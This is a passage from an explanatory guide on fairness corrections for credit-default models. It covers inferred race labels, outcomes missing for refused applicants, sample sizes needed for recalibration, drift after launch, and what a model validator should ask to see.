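With weights, an applicant with a 75% chance of belonging to B counts as three quarters of a B applicant and one quarter of an A applicant. With regression, the lender fits a line to approvals against the probability of belonging to B and takes the difference between the line's values at 0% and 100%. The regression is exactly right in the first column and the worst of the three in the second, because it relies on names and addresses having no connection with approval once the group is known.

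Xin and colleagues found errors in both directions in real data. They matched the voters to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex. Based on self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Mixing the groups would alone have reduced the measured gap to $1.71, but the gap measured with inferred race was $3.42, because the labelling errors were related to where people lived.

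One remedy is to rely on surname, which is less closely related to approval than address is. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and co-authors, 2023) introduced a method of this type that cut the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) combined regression with surnames only and with racial shares matched to applicants' incomes. In a partly simulated test on Los Angeles mortgage applications, the typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates fell from 10.6 percentage points with ordinary weighting to 2.2.

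Wrong group labels weaken group recalibration as well as reweighting and the direct correction. If the invented lender recalibrates by group using the most likely labels, with random errors, people labelled B with Z=0 get a PD of 10.8% instead of 14%, and the lender approves them. Profit rises from 9,200 to 9,500, whereas accurate labels would have raised it to 10,400. The calibration test would not reveal the problem, because people labelled B with that PD do default at 10.8%.

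The lender therefore needs some people whose group it knows. A bank with a mortgage business has them, because American law requires mortgage lenders to collect applicants' race. The bank can run BISG on those customers and count the errors. The error rate may not be exactly the same for personal loans, because the applicants differ.

A lender that adjusts its model until the measured gap closes can still leave part of the true gap open. Greenwald and colleagues fitted a simple model of lending to data from Lendio, an online loan marketplace, where the approval gap was 1.3 points when they classified applicants by BISG and 2.3 points when they used photographs. In their model, a lender that closed the whole BISG gap would leave about a quarter of the true gap open, because loans to non-Black applicants misclassified as Black would count toward closing the measured gap.

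### Applicants who never got a loan

A lender sees repayment only for the people it approved. If it uses those records to correct the model for everyone, the correction may be wrong for the people it refused.

Suppose loan officers at the invented lender had reviewed the 1,200 people in group B with a short-term loan (Z=1) and approved the 400 who seemed safest, judging by things that never entered the data. Those 400 default at 10% and the other 800 would default at 22%, for an average of 18%. The lender has repayment records only for the 400, so a recalibrated model would give all 1,200 people a PD of 10% and the lender would approve them. It would expect to earn 600 but would actually lose 1,800. The calibration curve on past loans would look perfect before launch, and the error would appear only afterwards, when people the old process would have refused defaulted far more often than predicted.

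Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, proposed a way to search for a fairer model despite the missing outcomes:

1. Fit a model of default to the funded loans.
2. Use it to predict the risk of the refused applicants, and treat the predictions as their outcomes. In one version, predictions replace the actual outcomes of funded loans as well.
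3. Among models that perform about as well as the current one on all applicants, choose the one with the smallest gap between groups.

One study tested its correction method on 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded 44.9% of them. It measured the gap in average predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and everyone else. The method reduced this gap with about the same AUC as the ordinary models. Testing on funded applicants only made the gap look smaller than it was for every method, and made several models look more accurate than they were.

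The method assumes that the application data capture everything that affected both the decision and repayment, an assumption that fails in the loan officer example. It also assumes that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. Coston and colleagues didn't have true outcomes for refused applicants, so they simulated decisions and defaults from the application data, which made the first assumption true by construction. Their result shows that the method works when that assumption holds, but a lender still has to check whether it holds for its own data.

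The requirement that everyone had some chance of approval is easy to check, and real data can fail it badly. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examined 390,644 applications to the online lender LendingClub in 2012. LendingClub had funded none of the 46% with credit scores below 660. There are no repayment records for such applicants, so any prediction of how they would repay is a guess. The files for refused and funded applications also recorded some features differently. For example, the loan amount for refused applications was the sum requested, but for funded loans it could be a smaller sum set by the lender.

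Statistical corrections can also give a precise-looking answer that the data don't support. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalysed 9,780 applications to a German bank, which had accepted 4,000 and seen 169 defaults. An earlier study, which shares an author with the new one, had corrected statistically for the bank's choice of customers. The reanalysis concluded that the lender cannot determine from the data how large this correction should be.

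Refused applicants' repayment on other loans gives a lender some evidence of how they would have repaid the one they were refused. Blattner and Nelson used this method for mortgages. More than 90% of the applicants in their data had at least one other loan on file, and among approved applicants, default on those loans was closely related to default on the mortgage. They also used changes in how strict lenders were. American banks lend more freely just before their Community Reinvestment Act examinations, and the extra loans show how people close to the cutoff repay.

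The most direct remedy is to approve at random some applicants who would normally be refused. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications this way. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the customers Monedo had accepted normally. When the researchers tested a scorecard on accepted customers alone, their estimate of its AUC was typically off by 0.12. Adding refused applicants, with outcomes drawn at random according to the default risk implied by an earlier score, reduced the error to 0.01.

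Using the refused applicants to train a better scorecard helped less. Ignoring them gave an AUC of 0.798, while eight established methods for including them gave AUCs between 0.668 and 0.804, and the researchers' own method reached 0.817. So a lender with limited time should probably fix its testing first.

The invented lender could run a trial cheaply by lending to 700 people drawn at random, without using their group, from the 2,800 whom the blind model refuses. It would expect to draw about 400 people from group A and 300 from group B, and to lose 250 overall, which is under 3% of its profit. The trial would let it estimate group B's default rate at Z=1 to within about 4 percentage points. But about 94 of the 700 borrowers would default, so the lender should keep the loans small.

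### How many loans a correction needs

Even with correct labels and complete outcomes, a default rate measured on a few loans may be far from the true one. The usual 95% confidence interval for a rate p measured on n loans is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Suppose the lender measures a 14% default rate for people in group B with Z=0.

| Loans measured | Standard error | 95% interval | Effect on profit of refusing all 800 such people |
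|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 points | 7.2% to 20.8% | from −960 to +1,760 |
| 800 | 1.2 points | 11.6% to 16.4% | from −80 to +880 |

The profit column uses the lender's margins of 3 earned on a good loan and 22 lost on a default. If the true default rate is 14%, refusing these people saves 400, and a correction fitted to 100 loans could easily cost more than that. A sample of 100 loans does show that the blind model's PD of 6.9% is probably too low, but not by how much. There is also about a one in three chance that the sample would show a default rate of 12% or less, and the lender would then approve everyone it should have refused. With 800 loans, that chance is about one in eighteen.

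With 800 loans, the interval starts at 11.6%, so the rate is still not clearly above the 12% cutoff. The lender would need about 1,160 loans to show that. It might reasonably act on 800 because it would lose little if it were wrong, but it should not describe the result as certain. The refused applicants are unlikely to see the matter as minor.

Lenders that check many groups will see some false alarms. If 20 groups are all perfectly calibrated, on average one of them will still fall outside its 95% interval. The lender can confirm a failure on new loans before changing the model. A small group can also pass when its PDs are wrong. With 100 loans and a 14% default rate, the check would usually miss a 5-point error in the PD.

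### Changes after launch

Default rates change with the economy, so a random split of old loans is too easy a test. Nayak split the Home Credit data by week, trained on the early weeks, calibrated on later ones and tested on the last, and measured the gaps between groups in both later periods. With this test, a lender will find out before launch if a correction works only in the period used to fit it.

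After launch, the lender can compare predicted and actual defaults. With recalibrated PDs, the invented lender makes 8,000 loans and expects 544 defaults, with a standard error of about 22, so more than about 590 would suggest that something has changed. For a single month's loans, a twelfth of the total, defaults would have to be nearly 30% higher than expected to suggest the same. Defaults also take months to appear. Until then, the lender can watch approval rates and average PDs by group, which are available immediately.

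Retraining can undo a correction or create new errors. Suppose the invented lender runs its blind model for a year and then retrains on that year's loans. All of them went to people with Z=0, so the new model can't learn the effect of Z. It would give everyone a PD of 6.9%, and the lender would approve all 10,000 applicants. The following year's data would contain the effect again. Keeping the older loans in the training data, or running a small trial every year, prevents this cycle. A 2026 study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, cited in the reanalysis of the German bank's data, found that filling in outcomes for refused applicants can raise a model's accuracy over repeated retraining while its recall, the share of bad loans it catches, collapses.

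A correction can also make the PDs less accurate for some people within a group. Suppose the 800 people in group B with Z=0 consist of 400 people under 30 who default at 20% and 400 older people who default at 8%. Group recalibration gives them all a PD of 14%, which overstates the older people's risk by 6 points, whereas the blind model understated it by 1.1. The lender now refuses 400 older people it should have approved. Only a separate calibration curve for each age band would reveal the error.

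McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, found similar effects outside credit. They used 168,550 records to test six corrections to the outputs of a model that predicted which students at an Ontario college would complete their programmes. The corrections moved errors between groups without consistently reducing them, and small marginalised groups remained poorly served. Two corrections favoured groups that were already advantaged, because the researchers' versions used group size to decide who was disadvantaged. A lender that uses ready-made software should check which group the software marks as disadvantaged, since the smallest group of applicants may well be the richest.

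### What a validator should ask to see

A validator is someone who checks a model independently of the people who built it. Lenders have no common standard for this work. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) drew on 35 interviews and found that firms differ widely in how they test for discrimination, and that examinations by regulators were the main reason they did it. Whatever the lender's usual practice, the validator of a corrected model should ask for:

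- **Calibration by group.** Predicted and actual default rates at each level of PD, with the number of loans and a confidence interval for each. The lender should state how it assigned people to groups, how often the labels are wrong, and which figures come from trial approvals.
- **Approval and error rates.** The rates for each group at the cutoff the lender will use, before and after the correction, with a count of the people whose decision changes in each direction. Error rates need an estimate of how refused applicants would have repaid, so the validator should see how they change under a more pessimistic estimate.
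- **Feature effects before and after.** For each feature that the correction changed, the original effect, the effect within each group and the corrected effect. For Z, these are 6.5, 4 and 4 points under the direct correction. If the corrected effect is far from the effect within groups, the lender has corrected something else.
- **Reason codes before and after.** The letters that the same refused applicants would get under the old and new models. The validator should change the first reason listed in a sample of files and confirm that the PD moves.
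- **Profit.** The expected profit at the actual cutoff, measured on loans made after the training period, with a range and not just a single figure.
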